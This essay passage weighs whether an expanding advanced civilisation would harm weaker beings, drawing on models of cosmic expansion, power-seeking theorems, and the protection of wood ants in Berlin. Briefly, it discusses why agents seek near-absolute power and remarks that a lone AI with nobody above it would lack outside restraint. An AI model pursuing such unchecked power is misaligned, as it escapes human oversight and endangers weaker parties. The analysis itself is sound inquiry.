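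The difficulty about ranking fades as power approaches its maximum. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position offers more, whatever the agent's goals. Nobody will ever have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents with a good chance of getting it will be tempted, unless they already expect things to go very well or would have to give up a great deal. The thesis predicts much less in a crowded world like the one in which Gallow is reluctant to become a billionaire. Even the strongest there can't hope for nearly absolute power, and seeking power is risky and means giving up the chance of a quiet life.

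A civilisation that can launch self-replicating probes into empty space, with nobody able to stop it, is much closer to the tempting case than any human has ever been. Step one is most plausible for such an agent, and human moderation is a poor guide to how it would behave. But power in Tarsney's sense does not have to come at anyone's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want incompatible things and will not give way. We also can't infer what an agent wants power for from the fact that it wants power. Thorstad notes that the theorem of Turner and colleagues fits an agent that wants to save the whales as well as any other. A civilisation that wanted above all to protect weaker beings across the galaxy would have as much reason as a paperclip maker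 to reach other stars first.

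## Could growth last, and would competition favour those who ignore the weak?

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, noted that the figure had doubled in thirty years, which amounts to growing tenfold in a century. At that pace, human energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years. It would equal the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, in about 1,300:

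100 × log₁₀(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1,330 years.

If the energy came from something other than sunlight, such as fusion, Earth would be about 50°C hotter after 400 years. The first weaker beings to suffer would be those on the growing civilisation's own planet. After that, the civilisation would have to slow its growth or leave the planet.

If the civilisation spread beyond the solar system and kept growing tenfold every century, it would need ten suns 100 years after using up its own, a hundred after 200 years, and about three million after 650 years. About 100 stars lie within 20 light years of the Sun, and at that density even ships travelling at the speed of light could have reached only about three million by then. From that point on, the speed of light limits its growth, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 10,000 years, another century adds only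 3 per cent to that volume. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes the general point that nothing can colonise exponentially for ever, because each colonist takes up space.

Even cubic growth ends, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The astronomer David Kipping, quoted in Universe Today's *David Kipping has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, compares this to friction on a spreading infection.

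So "expanding without limit" cannot mean endless exponential growth. But step two of the ant argument only requires some civilisations to keep expanding until they reach weaker beings, and a sphere that grows by 3 per cent a century still takes in everything in its path.

### Growth that collapses

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that fast growth may be impossible to sustain, so a civilisation might never spread across the galaxy. This could explain why nobody has seen any aliens. They question the usual assumption that aliens would fill the galaxy as humans filled the Earth, because human populations that grow exponentially often, and perhaps always, do so in a way that ends the growth. They cite Easter Island, where many believe the population fell sharply after people used up their resources. Other human populations, such as the !Kung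 San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially at all, though they are just as intelligent.

If aliens face similar constraints, a fast-growing civilisation must either slow its growth or collapse. Civilisations that slowed might not have reached Earth yet. Others might have collapsed on one planet, across one solar system, or even after filling the galaxy, leaving what Haqq-Misra and Baum call a "graveyard civilization".

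These outcomes differ greatly for weaker beings. Slow growth gives distant ones more time, and early collapse protects everyone who lives elsewhere. But a civilisation that collapses only after filling the galaxy has already reached everyone in it, so its collapse comes too late to protect them.

Wright and colleagues accept that exponential growth soon runs into physical limits, but they don't see why it should end in permanent collapse when it could just slow down, or why a collapse would stop settlement. Their main objection is to what they call the "monocultural fallacy", which takes an explanation that could fit one culture and applies it to every culture of every species for all time. They credit the point to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that a lack of interest in space travel might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why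 they also did so in 599,000 BC, or why nobody came from Procyon IV.

The fallacy also applies within a single species. Colonies light years apart can't share an economy or a government because messages take years to arrive, so they are unlikely to collapse together. Wright and colleagues compare them to the bands of early humans who left Africa. Many may have exhausted their land and died out, but the species still spread.

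They then worked out how long the slowest plausible settlers would take to fill the Milky Way. Their ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as existing space probes, and can travel at most 33 light years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. These settlers would still fill the galaxy within a billion years, a small part of its age, because the stars drift and carry each colony past new neighbours. No colony has to grow, and sustainable colonies would fill the galaxy faster because they last longer and can launch more ships.

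This is a convincing reply to the idea that sustainability would keep the galaxy empty. Other researchers have suggested that colonies which lose interest in expanding could block the rest from spreading and leave large gaps where young civilisations develop undisturbed, but the drift of the stars would close those gaps too. The reply is weaker if civilisations are extremely rare. If there were only three, for example, one explanation could easily apply to them all, provided none had founded many independent colonies.

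### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

The physicist Frank Tipler took the argument further in "Extraterrestrial Beings Do Not Exist" (*Physics Today*, April 1981). According to Science Frontiers' *Don't build von Neumann machines* (1982), he argued that the first intelligent civilisation would inevitably spread everywhere, in person or through self-replicating machines. Humans can detect neither visitors nor machines, so Tipler concluded that humans are the first. Leonard Ornstein pointed out in a letter to *Physics Today* that Tipler had replaced Hart's human-like settlers with machines because machines need no life support and are less fragile. Tipler estimated that exploring or colonising the galaxy would take less than 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

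Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that nobody sensible would build self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they thought the probes were too much like a virus, a danger both to their makers and to any species they met. They also thought that warlike civilisations would not last long enough to launch them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes their argument that aggressive societies destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, while the survivors have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect. They conclude that the societies that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism".

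If they are right, natural selection counts against the ant argument before expansion begins. But Sagan and Newman saw that the filter would have to work "with very high precision" on every state and every individual, which is a demanding condition. The physicist Olson (2020) notes in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that staying at home requires everyone to agree, because one isolated decision to launch one spacecraft is enough to start expansion.

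Groups that all have apocalyptic weapons have to get along because each can destroy the others. They learn to be careful with equals, but not necessarily to care about beings who have no weapons, which are the beings the ant argument is about.

Careful civilisations could restrain others as well as themselves. The danger that Sagan and Newman described gives them a reason to stop anyone who launches careless probes, and Berezin suggests that civilisations that control their own growth would forcibly constrain younger ones, because uncontrolled expansion nearby would endanger them. Such policing could save the weak even if the police cared only about themselves, but it only works where the police are already present. Wright and colleagues make a similar point about hypothetical fleets of machines sent to destroy all life. By the time such a fleet had crossed the galaxy, its targets could be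 millions of years more advanced, and a fleet that kept up with them would itself be a galaxy-spanning civilisation. A reliable police force would therefore have to expand too, which leaves open how it would treat the weak.

Engineers might also make probes less dangerous. The 2022 editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes a proposal by the space engineer Alex Ellery to give each probe a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. After a set number of generations, the probe's memory would degrade and copying would stop. But cancers get round the biological version, and according to the editorial, probes would need several layers of protection. This answers Sagan and Newman's worry about makers who want to be careful, but doesn't help if the makers are careless.

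Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that nobody clearly won the debate. Tipler had the better argument on the narrow question of whether every civilisation would show restraint, if there are many of them.

### What a frontier selects for

Once several groups are expanding, competition between them might matter more than their founders' goals. In 1998, the economist Hanson asked what kind of settler would end up in front. He assumed that settlers' values vary, that each colony can act on its own, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

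If colonies at the leading edge regularly send out more surviving "seeds" than they need to hold their place, some settlers could give up part of that surplus for speed, by leaving sooner or flying faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The process stops only when no surplus is left. In Hanson's model, a colony at the front may therefore launch a huge number of seeds, of which only one on average survives to settle another star. Those settlers burn the cosmic commons by using up whatever helps them go faster.

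The result depends on nobody coordinating. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of personalities among humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Some might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might disturb them as little as possible. If they agree on rules before anyone leaves, and can enforce them, they could avoid the race.

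Even an uncoordinated race selects for speed, which is different from indifference to the weak. Hanson's own model predicts that settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up and have no time for slow projects such as building large structures around stars. They therefore leave many resources unused, and the model allows for lone inhabited systems like ours to survive in large, quiet regions even if the settlers don't care about them.

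### Does mercy slow anyone down?

Competition would favour those who ignore the weak only if caring about them made an expanding civilisation slower. Carl Shulman considered a closely related case on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagining two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the two would spread almost equally fast, because the Eudaimonians could wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies. Their probes would only have to carry some extra instructions, which he guessed might slow them by one part in a trillion, or a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years.

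Only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends long before such a tiny difference matters. In an infinite universe it would eventually be fatal, since the Locusts would get ahead and surround the patient settlers. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact far better than genes would. Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed that patient settlers could win this way but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to build self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

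Settlers can put off creating happiness until the race is over, but to spare the weak they have to leave inhabited systems alone along the way. This would delay them very little. Suppose they cross the galaxy in hops of ten light years, and whenever a star is inhabited they stop at another one five light years to the side. Each detour adds about 2.4 light years. A crossing of 100,000 light years takes 10,000 hops, so if one star in a thousand is inhabited, the settlers make about ten detours and travel 24 light years further, a delay of 0.024 per cent. If one star in a million is inhabited, they will probably make no detours at all. Between galaxies the delay is almost zero, because a probe needs only one suitable star in each galaxy and spends nearly all its time in transit.

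Competition for speed at the frontier therefore does little to favour civilisations that ignore the weak. The temptation to use a spared star is stronger later, when other settlers have filled in the space behind the frontier and it is the last star nearby that nobody is using. Protecting it may also mean guarding it against less scrupulous neighbours. Sparing the star means forgoing its resources, and guarding it takes more, but a civilisation that has already won the race can choose to do both.

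One civilisation is enough to fill an empty galaxy, as Tipler reasoned, but an indifferent one need not take over a galaxy where others are also expanding. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, all expand equally fast, and one expander in a hundred is indifferent to weaker beings, then indifferent civilisations would hold about one region in a hundred.

Selection may be much stronger at the moment of launch. Suppose half of all civilisations care about weaker beings, but fear of doing harm means only one in a hundred of them ever expands, while one in ten of the indifferent ones does. Then ten of every eleven expanding civilisations are indifferent. Sagan and Newman's restraint could make this worse, because if all the careful civilisations stayed at home, only careless ones would expand.

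### How many expanders are there?

In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) models expansion across many galaxies, assuming that some fraction of advanced civilisations try to get as many resources as they can. These civilisations appear at random places, and each spreads outward in a sphere at a constant speed. Their probes take perhaps a thousand to ten thousand years to reproduce and move on from a galaxy, then millions of years to coast to the next. Even if most civilisations never expand like this, the model still produces enormous domains of fully settled galaxies. In the 27 scenarios Olson examined, the nearest visible domain typically covered around 1 per cent of the sky, and finding it would usually mean studying galaxies about a billion light years away.

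Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a similar model of what they call "grabby" aliens, who expand steadily, visibly change the space they control, and stop only when they meet one another. The model has three parameters:

- *The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.* Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a typical date for one to begin.
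- *The speed at which they expand.* Slow expanders would appear as huge patches in the sky. Nobody has seen any, so they probably travel at more than half the speed of light.
- *The number of hard steps between dead matter and a grabby civilisation.* If there are *n* steps, each very unlikely in the time available, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. Their middle estimate for *n* is 6, which means that doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

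The hard steps make humans look surprisingly early. Many stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long, and with so much more time, most advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby aliens will soon have taken all the space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must appear before then. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

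These numbers assume that grabby civilisations exist, and the evidence for that is indirect. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, humans appeared much less early, and their timing needs less explanation. Hanson and colleagues think it unlikely that life could arise only on planets so much like Earth. They expect expansion because, on Earth, species and cultures have tended to move into new territory whenever they could. They add that motives hardly matter to such selection, and that rare exceptions could transform the universe even if almost no civilisations expanded.

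The model does not specify what happens to the weak. Hanson and colleagues write that grabby aliens prevent life like ours from appearing in the space they control, which sounds like the ant argument, but they also allow that other civilisations might be born there. They exclude such civilisations from the calculation because the inhabitants would see that they were living in somebody else's territory. An empire that kept every inhabited planet as a nature reserve would fit the model as well as one that destroyed them all.

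It does suggest how rarely the question would come up. If a thousand civilisations stay at home for each one that turns grabby, then a typical grabby empire contains only about one of them for every 100 to 30,000 galaxies. (Planets with animals but no technology could be far more common.)

### Would one agent end up with everything?

In the 2019 paper that proposes an upper limit on growth, Berezin argues that competition leads to monopoly. If so, the attitude of a single agent would decide what happens to every weaker being within its reach. In his model, agents start with slightly different wealth, invest all of it, and have equally efficient technology. An agent that starts with wealth *s* − *nε* then has wealth proportional to (*s* − *nε*)ᵗ after *t* steps. As *t* grows, the richest agent's share approaches 100 per cent, which Berezin says would happen even under completely fair competition.

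Berezin's formula already contains the conclusion, because it makes richer agents grow faster. Raising each agent's starting wealth to the power *t* means multiplying it at every step by a number equal to that starting wealth. If two agents start with 2.00 and 1.98 units, the richer one doubles its wealth at each step, while the other multiplies its own by only 1.98. If their technology really were equally efficient, one would expect both to double.

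| Steps | Richer agent's share, Berezin's rule | Richer agent's share, equal growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.3% |

Berezin argues that a richer agent grows at a faster rate because it can spend more energy and so reach more new resources. That explains why it gains more in total, but not why it gains more for each unit it invests. Sometimes a richer agent would gain more per unit. For example, only a rich agent has the resources to build a first starship, and whoever reaches the stars alone may keep them all. But this advantage disappears once the other agent has a starship too.

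The relative gap between expanding civilisations should usually narrow. If two spread at the same speed in different directions and one starts a century earlier, it will hold 57 per cent of their combined volume when the later one has been expanding for 1,000 years. After 100,000 years, its share will be 50.1 per cent. Faster expanders or conquerors could still produce a monopoly, but Berezin hasn't shown that competition always leads to one.

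The rest of Berezin's argument depends on the monopoly. A sphere has the least surface to defend for its volume, so he expects agents to store their wealth in a single sphere, which eventually becomes massive enough to collapse into a black hole. An owner who foresaw this could divide the wealth between two spheres. Berezin replies that no one is really in control and that anyone who holds back will be exploited. That gives agents a reason to keep growing, but not to keep everything in one place. The collapse would also come too late to protect many weaker beings. A cold body has to be more than twice as massive as the Sun to become a black hole under its own weight, and the Sun's planets together have only about a seventh of a per cent of its mass. Before it collapsed, the civilisation would have taken apart its home system and probably a system that was home to others.

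### What searches have found

A civilisation that uses a large share of its star's light can't easily hide it, because energy is conserved and the light it absorbs has to leave again, mostly as infrared heat. Wright and colleagues proposed looking for this heat because the method assumes only the conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics and that nothing travels much faster than light. A species that used more than a few per cent of a galaxy's starlight would noticeably change how the galaxy looks in the infrared.

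Ivliev (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that the G-HAT survey by Wright and colleagues, which used data from the WISE space telescope, found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilisation. Ivliev concludes that civilisations which use the energy of a whole galaxy are rare or absent. In 1998, Hanson cited a search which found that no civilisation around the nearby stars it covered was intercepting as much as 1 per cent of its star's light. These results are evidence against civilisations that grow until they use most of the available energy, but much weaker evidence against civilisations that use little. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that if only sustainable civilisations last, even a galaxy full of them might give off too little heat to notice.

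Ivliev, an independent researcher, thinks successful expansion would be quiet. He imagines machines that run mines, factories and computers beyond their makers' planet with little help. A civilisation with such machines could send out probes of about ten kilograms at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in roughly nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send one to every star within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived built two or three more, the network could grow to between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

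The purpose would be to keep a backup. Ivliev argues that a backup is worth sending if the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of surviving it, exceeds the value of the resources used, and a civilisation with automated industry would hardly miss them. He expects the probes to limit their numbers, waste little energy and avoid planets with life. The ant argument would fail at its third step for such expanders, because they would use hardly anything that weaker beings need.

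Ivliev makes a good case that quiet expansion is possible and would take few resources. He is less convincing on why expansion would stay quiet. He rejects the idea that every advanced civilisation would refuse to expand, because civilisations have different values and a small minority could seed a large region. By the same reasoning, not every civilisation would stay quiet, since just one with greedier aims could build Dyson spheres. He also doubts that the galaxy is full of hidden probes. Nobody has found one in the Solar System, so he thinks it more likely that no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever developed the necessary industry.

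The absence of visible aliens is evidence that expanding civilisations destroy weaker beings, rather than spare them, only if such civilisations are common and conspicuous enough for us to see. The quiet machines Ivliev describes would not meet the second condition.

The silence is even harder to interpret if civilisations expand quickly. Olson calculates that the chance of seeing at least one expanding civilisation is 1 − *v*³/*c*³, where *v* is its speed and *c* the speed of light. The subtracted term accounts for civilisations that started close enough to have arrived already, which would leave nobody here to look. At half the speed of light the chance is 88 per cent, but at nine-tenths only 27 per cent. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that set out at that higher speed from a billion light years away would become visible about 110 million years before it arrived.

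The formula relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories on which more observers in our situation exist. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows that the same principle makes slow expansion look much more likely. It favours a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light over nine-tenths by a factor of 729, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to appear. A thorough survey that found no expanding civilisations would partly reverse this shift towards slow expansion.

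Finding a galaxy that glows with waste heat would not settle how expanding civilisations treat weaker beings. The heat would show that somebody had taken nearly all of the galaxy's starlight, but no telescope could detect from a billion light years away whether they had left one small star uncovered for the beings who lived there.

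## What does the way humans treat ants and other animals show?

Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so humans are the only powerful beings whose behaviour we can check. What happens to an anthill on a building site depends on the country and the kind of ant, and sometimes the builders have to wait. People who make the ant argument overlook this when they assume that builders destroy any anthill in their way.

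### One nest in Lichterfelde

In July 2025, a wood ant nest turned up on a former US Army training ground at the southern edge of Berlin, where the developer Groth Group was clearing land for 2,500 flats. The local nature conservation office refused Groth permission to move the nest. According to The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?*, the office refused because nests can be moved only between mid-March and mid-May, as the colony needs time to prepare its new home for the winter.

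BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) reported that Groth had already moved 993 sand lizards off the site. The ants, *Formica polyctena*, had built their nest under brambles and hops, where it was easy to miss. The office offered an arrangement for a 25-metre zone around the nest so that work could continue, but the magazine described this as a makeshift solution.

The ants probably caused much less delay than the headlines suggested, although the case looks like Hawking's dam with the ending reversed, since a project for 6,000 people stops for one anthill. That summer, two members of Berlin's parliament asked the Senate, the city's government, whether the project was on time (Brinker and Laatsch 2025, *Neu-Lichterfelde*). The district replied in August that it could see no major delays and that the contract allowed until mid-2033 for the first homes. In September, two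 days after The Berliner's story, Groth and the district said in a joint statement that they had planned for wildlife from the start.

Early in 2026 Groth sold most of the project. In *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen*, Schmeichel (2026), the publisher of BERLINboxx, blamed the ants, or at least thought they had exhausted Groth's patience after 14 years of permits and conditions. In *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*, two other members of parliament, Brychcy and Zillich (2026), asked the Senate whether that was true. The Senate answered that it did not know Groth's reasons, that the parties had solved the problem of the extra nest together, and that a single anthill was no obstacle to the whole project, which was still on its contractual schedule. It did not say what the solution was or what had happened to the colony.

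There are more ordinary explanations for the sale. The new owners are the city's housing company degewo and the developer WÖHR + BAUER. assetphysics' *degewo and WÖHR + BAUER take over Lichterfelde Süd residential construction project* reprints an announcement in which WÖHR + BAUER's managing director complained that high interest rates, capital requirements and nervous investors were holding back building in general. According to WÖHR + BAUER's *Start der Ausschreibung zur Erschließung* (2026), the partners put the roads and other site works out to tender in June 2026. They now plan about 2,700 homes and hope to start building before the end of the year and finish by 2035.

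Groth bought the land in 2012. Leffler (2023) noted in *Wohnprojekt Neulichterfelde* that by February 2023, after more than ten years of planning, building had not started. The wait from July 2025 to mid-March 2026 is eight months, in a project that will have taken 23 years if it finishes on time. Urban Aykal, the district councillor for nature, had doubted that work would begin in spring 2026 even without the anthill, and in June the new owners were still looking for contractors.

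The nest affected when people would build, but nobody proposed giving up the flats for it. The larger concession to wildlife was in the plan from the start, under which 61 of the site's 97 hectares (63 per cent) will remain as pasture and habitat.

The conservation office stopped Groth from moving the ants at once, when a move might well have killed the colony. Groth may have given the ants no weight, which would make *w* zero in the inequality *wV* + *B* > *C*. But other people, who gave wood ants some weight, had passed a law that made destroying the nest worse for Groth than leaving it alone. Humans were the stronger side, but they were not a single agent, and those who cared about the ants could restrain those who did not. A civilisation of many factions might protect weaker beings in the same way, but a lone AI with nobody above it would lack this restraint.

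### Which ants count

Wood ants get this sort of treatment all over Germany. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, moves their nests whenever it finds them during construction, according to its *We protect even the smallest creatures*. It has moved two from Karower Kreuz station in Berlin and one from the site of a bridge over the river Nuthe in Brandenburg. Workers carry the nest in large paper bags. At the new site, they put a ring of sugar around it to feed the ants until they have adapted, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Protection even for the smallest*. Near Dessau, an ant specialist chose a new site only 200 metres away because the vibrations of a car might have harmed the colony, as Aussiedlerbote's *A group of ants relocates close to Dessau* reported. Saxony runs a three-day course with sessions on mapping nests, moving them and the law, according to LaNU's timetable, *Ameisenschutz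 im Freistaat Sachsen* (2026).

In Elon Musk's analogy, road builders destroy an anthill without any ill will towards the ants, but his own company had to promise to treat ants better. In February 2020, Tesla began clearing 92 hectares of forest at Grünheide, near Berlin, for a car factory. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* described plans to dig out numerous ant colonies with shovels and small diggers and move them elsewhere, along with reptiles and five bats. Tesla still cleared the forest, but it also promised 400 birdhouses and, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Tesla searches for bats and resettles ants in preparation for German gigafactory*, three times as many new trees as it cut down.

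German law gives only some ants special protection. The Federal Species Protection Ordinance lists the mound-building wood ants, including *Formica polyctena*, as "specially protected", so nobody may kill them or damage their nests without official permission. Seven of the 24 *Formica* species are wood ants in the strict sense, according to *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, a talk for railway staff (Berger, 2024). Most of Germany's more than one hundred ant species have only the general protection given to all wild animals, which forbids killing them without a reasonable cause, such as digging foundations.

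People give two main reasons for singling out wood ants. Deutsche Bahn cites their place on the Red List of endangered species. Foresters value them because a colony eats tens of thousands of caterpillars and other pests around its nest. The first reason is concern for a species and the second is mostly concern for trees, so neither is about what losing its home is like for an ant.

How people treat ants can depend on whether they consider them pests. In January 2026, the city-owned Berlin landlord HOWOGE told tenants that it had found pharaoh ants on several floors and would get rid of them free of charge (*Pest control/Pharaoh ant control in your house Erich-Kurz-Str. 5*, 2026). Stadt Karlsruhe's *Niederschrift Sitzung Ausschuss für öffentliche Einrichtungen* (2026) records that a committee heard in April about the city's long-term campaign against invasive ants. Bellersheim's slides, *Bekämpfung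 der Tapinoma Magnum* (2026), name the target species and list flyers, public meetings and letters to affected households. By contrast, the town of Geesthacht, near Hamburg, let wood ants live beside a playground. A town official quoted in Herzogtum direkt's *Kinder und Waldameisen teilen sich einen Lebensraum* (2024) said that the ants posed no direct danger and welcomed them as a sign of a healthy environment.

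If a colony of black garden ants had been ten metres from the nest in Lichterfelde, Groth's diggers could have gone through it the same afternoon. The builder, the site and the enormous difference in power would have been the same, and as far as anyone knows the two kinds of ant have similar minds, but only one kind is on the list. So the difference in power can't be what decides the outcome, though it is usually the only factor people mention when they tell the anthill story.

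The law does not always protect even the animals on the list. In *Natur in Berlin* (2025), the conservation group NABU Berlin accuses an investor of several legal breaches at Pankower Tor, a housing site where the city's last natterjack toads live. The group has gone to court against the Senate department responsible for the environment. Schmeichel thinks the authorities nearly always side with nature, and cites official figures according to which species protection affects 17 Berlin housing projects with about 12,300 flats and has delayed 11 of the projects. A more ordinary case is the bus depot described in *Neubau eines Betriebshofes für E-Busse in der Säntisstraße* (2025), by the city's transport company, BVG. After people saw sand lizards on the site in the summer of 2023, BVG fenced the ground, trapped the lizards and prepared a new habitat for them. Building had begun by the end of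 2025.

### A species can thrive while its members die

Whether humans are good or bad for ants depends on what one counts. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) combined 489 studies in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or roughly two and a half million for each person. Together they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. Spread evenly over the world's ice-free land, they would number about 150 per square metre, which would put 54 million on the 36 hectares in Lichterfelde that will become housing. The true number there is probably lower, because ants are densest in the tropics, but it is still far too many to relocate in paper bags.

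Ants as a group have done well alongside a species that mostly ignores them, but some kinds of ant have not. In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Cong Liu, Evan Economo and colleagues (2025) used DNA from museum specimens to work out how ant populations in Fiji had changed over thousands of years, since a shrinking population leaves traces in its genes. They found that 79 per cent of the ant species that live only in Fiji are in decline. Most of the declines began after people first reached the islands, about 3,000 years ago, and they sped up in the last 300 years with global trade and modern farming. The losses took centuries, and they required neither hostility towards the ants nor bulldozers. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of what the ant argument describes.

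The record is worse for larger animals. Farming takes up over a third of the world's land and nearly half of the land that isn't ice or desert. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million. The UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in its 2019 *Global Assessment* that about one million of the world's roughly eight million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction, and that at least 680 vertebrate species had died out since 1500. However, governments and others protect 17.6 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*, and in 2022 governments agreed to aim for 30 per cent by 2030.

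Much of this protected land is mountain or desert that few people wanted, so humans gave up less than the percentage suggests. Still, an indifferent species would not have protected 17.6 per cent of the land, or would have done so only where it expected something in return.

Farmed animals show that the strong can keep the weak around in large numbers and still disregard their interests. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Chickens are among the most numerous birds in history, but a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks.

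When people ask whether an advanced civilisation would "spare" humanity, they may be asking whether the species would survive, whether the people now alive would, or whether anyone would take what those people want into account. These can come apart completely:

| Animals | Does the kind survive? | Do people spare individuals? | Do the animals' interests count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood ants in Germany | Yes | Often, by moving the nest | They can affect when people build, but seldom whether |
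| Pharaoh ants in Berlin flats | Yes | No | No |
| Ants found only in Fiji | Most species are declining | Only by accident | No |
| Farmed chickens | Yes, in the billions | No | A little, through welfare laws |

Chickens show a gap in the inequality, in which a large *B*, or usefulness to the strong, counts in favour of the weak. Chickens are extremely useful to humans, which is why there are so many of them and also why humans keep them in such poor conditions. Humans do have some concern for them, so *w* is not zero. The European Union has banned the barest kind of battery cage since 2012, and farmers and shoppers have paid for that ban. But this small concern has not outweighed the wish for cheap meat. A civilisation that found humans useful might likewise keep many of them in conditions that no human would choose.

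### People who could plead their case

Humans, unlike ants, could explain to an advanced civilisation what they want, but human history gives little reason to expect that this would protect them. By 1828 the Cherokee, whose land lay in the south-eastern United States, had a written language, a constitution and a newspaper. They won a case against the state of Georgia in the Supreme Court in 1832. When a small group ceded the nation's land by treaty in 1835, more than 15,000 Cherokee signed a protest that every member of Congress could understand. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 people west, and thousands of them died.

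The Americans who did this fully understood what they were doing and to whom. They wanted the land. But the vote was that close because many senators gave weight to what the Cherokee wanted, so this wasn't the indifference that people show to crabgrass. The two sides were also much closer in power than builders and ants, and settlers needed exactly the kind of land that the Cherokee lived on. The case shows that speech, and even a win in court, may not save the weak from a stronger party that badly wants what they have. It is much weaker evidence about how a stronger party would treat them if it hardly needed what they have.

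### Where the comparison breaks

The way humans treat ants supports a prediction about how an advanced civilisation would treat humans only if the two cases share the features that cause the outcome. Those features seem to be how much room the strong leave for the weak, what they get from the weak, how much they give up by sparing them, and whether any of the strong care. Humans facing an advanced civilisation would be in a different position from ants facing humans on most of these.

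Ants survive largely because human building leaves gaps. A colony of black garden ants needs only a crack in the pavement and something sweet, though the food may be poor. Freie Universität Berlin's *New study reveals urban ants more willing to accept low-quality food* (2026) reports that in the city these ants will drink weak sugar solutions that they typically refuse in the countryside. Humans need a whole climate and the light of a star, and a finished Dyson sphere would have no gap big enough to provide these unless somebody left one on purpose. The outlook for humans is therefore worse than we might infer from the number of ants. This difference matters less if an expanding civilisation hurries past most stars, since it would leave whole solar systems untouched.

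Humans also depend on the living world in a way that a star-sized civilisation might not. Ants turn over soil, spread seeds and eat pests, so a country that wiped them out would harm itself, and some of the protection that people give to nature is self-interest. An advanced civilisation that ran on starlight and machinery would get nothing comparable from Earth's forests or from the people who live among them. This too makes things worse for the weak. (Whether humans could offer such a civilisation anything else is a separate matter.)

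On the other hand, humans have far fewer resources than an expanding civilisation would. They have one planet, and Berlin is short of housing, so land set aside there for sand lizards is land that other people wanted. A civilisation with a billion stars would give up only a billionth of them by leaving one alone, a far smaller share than the 63 per cent given up at the site in Lichterfelde. If a civilisation with that much had the same regard for weaker beings as humans have for ants, it would protect much more than humans do. This is the most important difference in humanity's favour, unless the civilisation is wholly indifferent.

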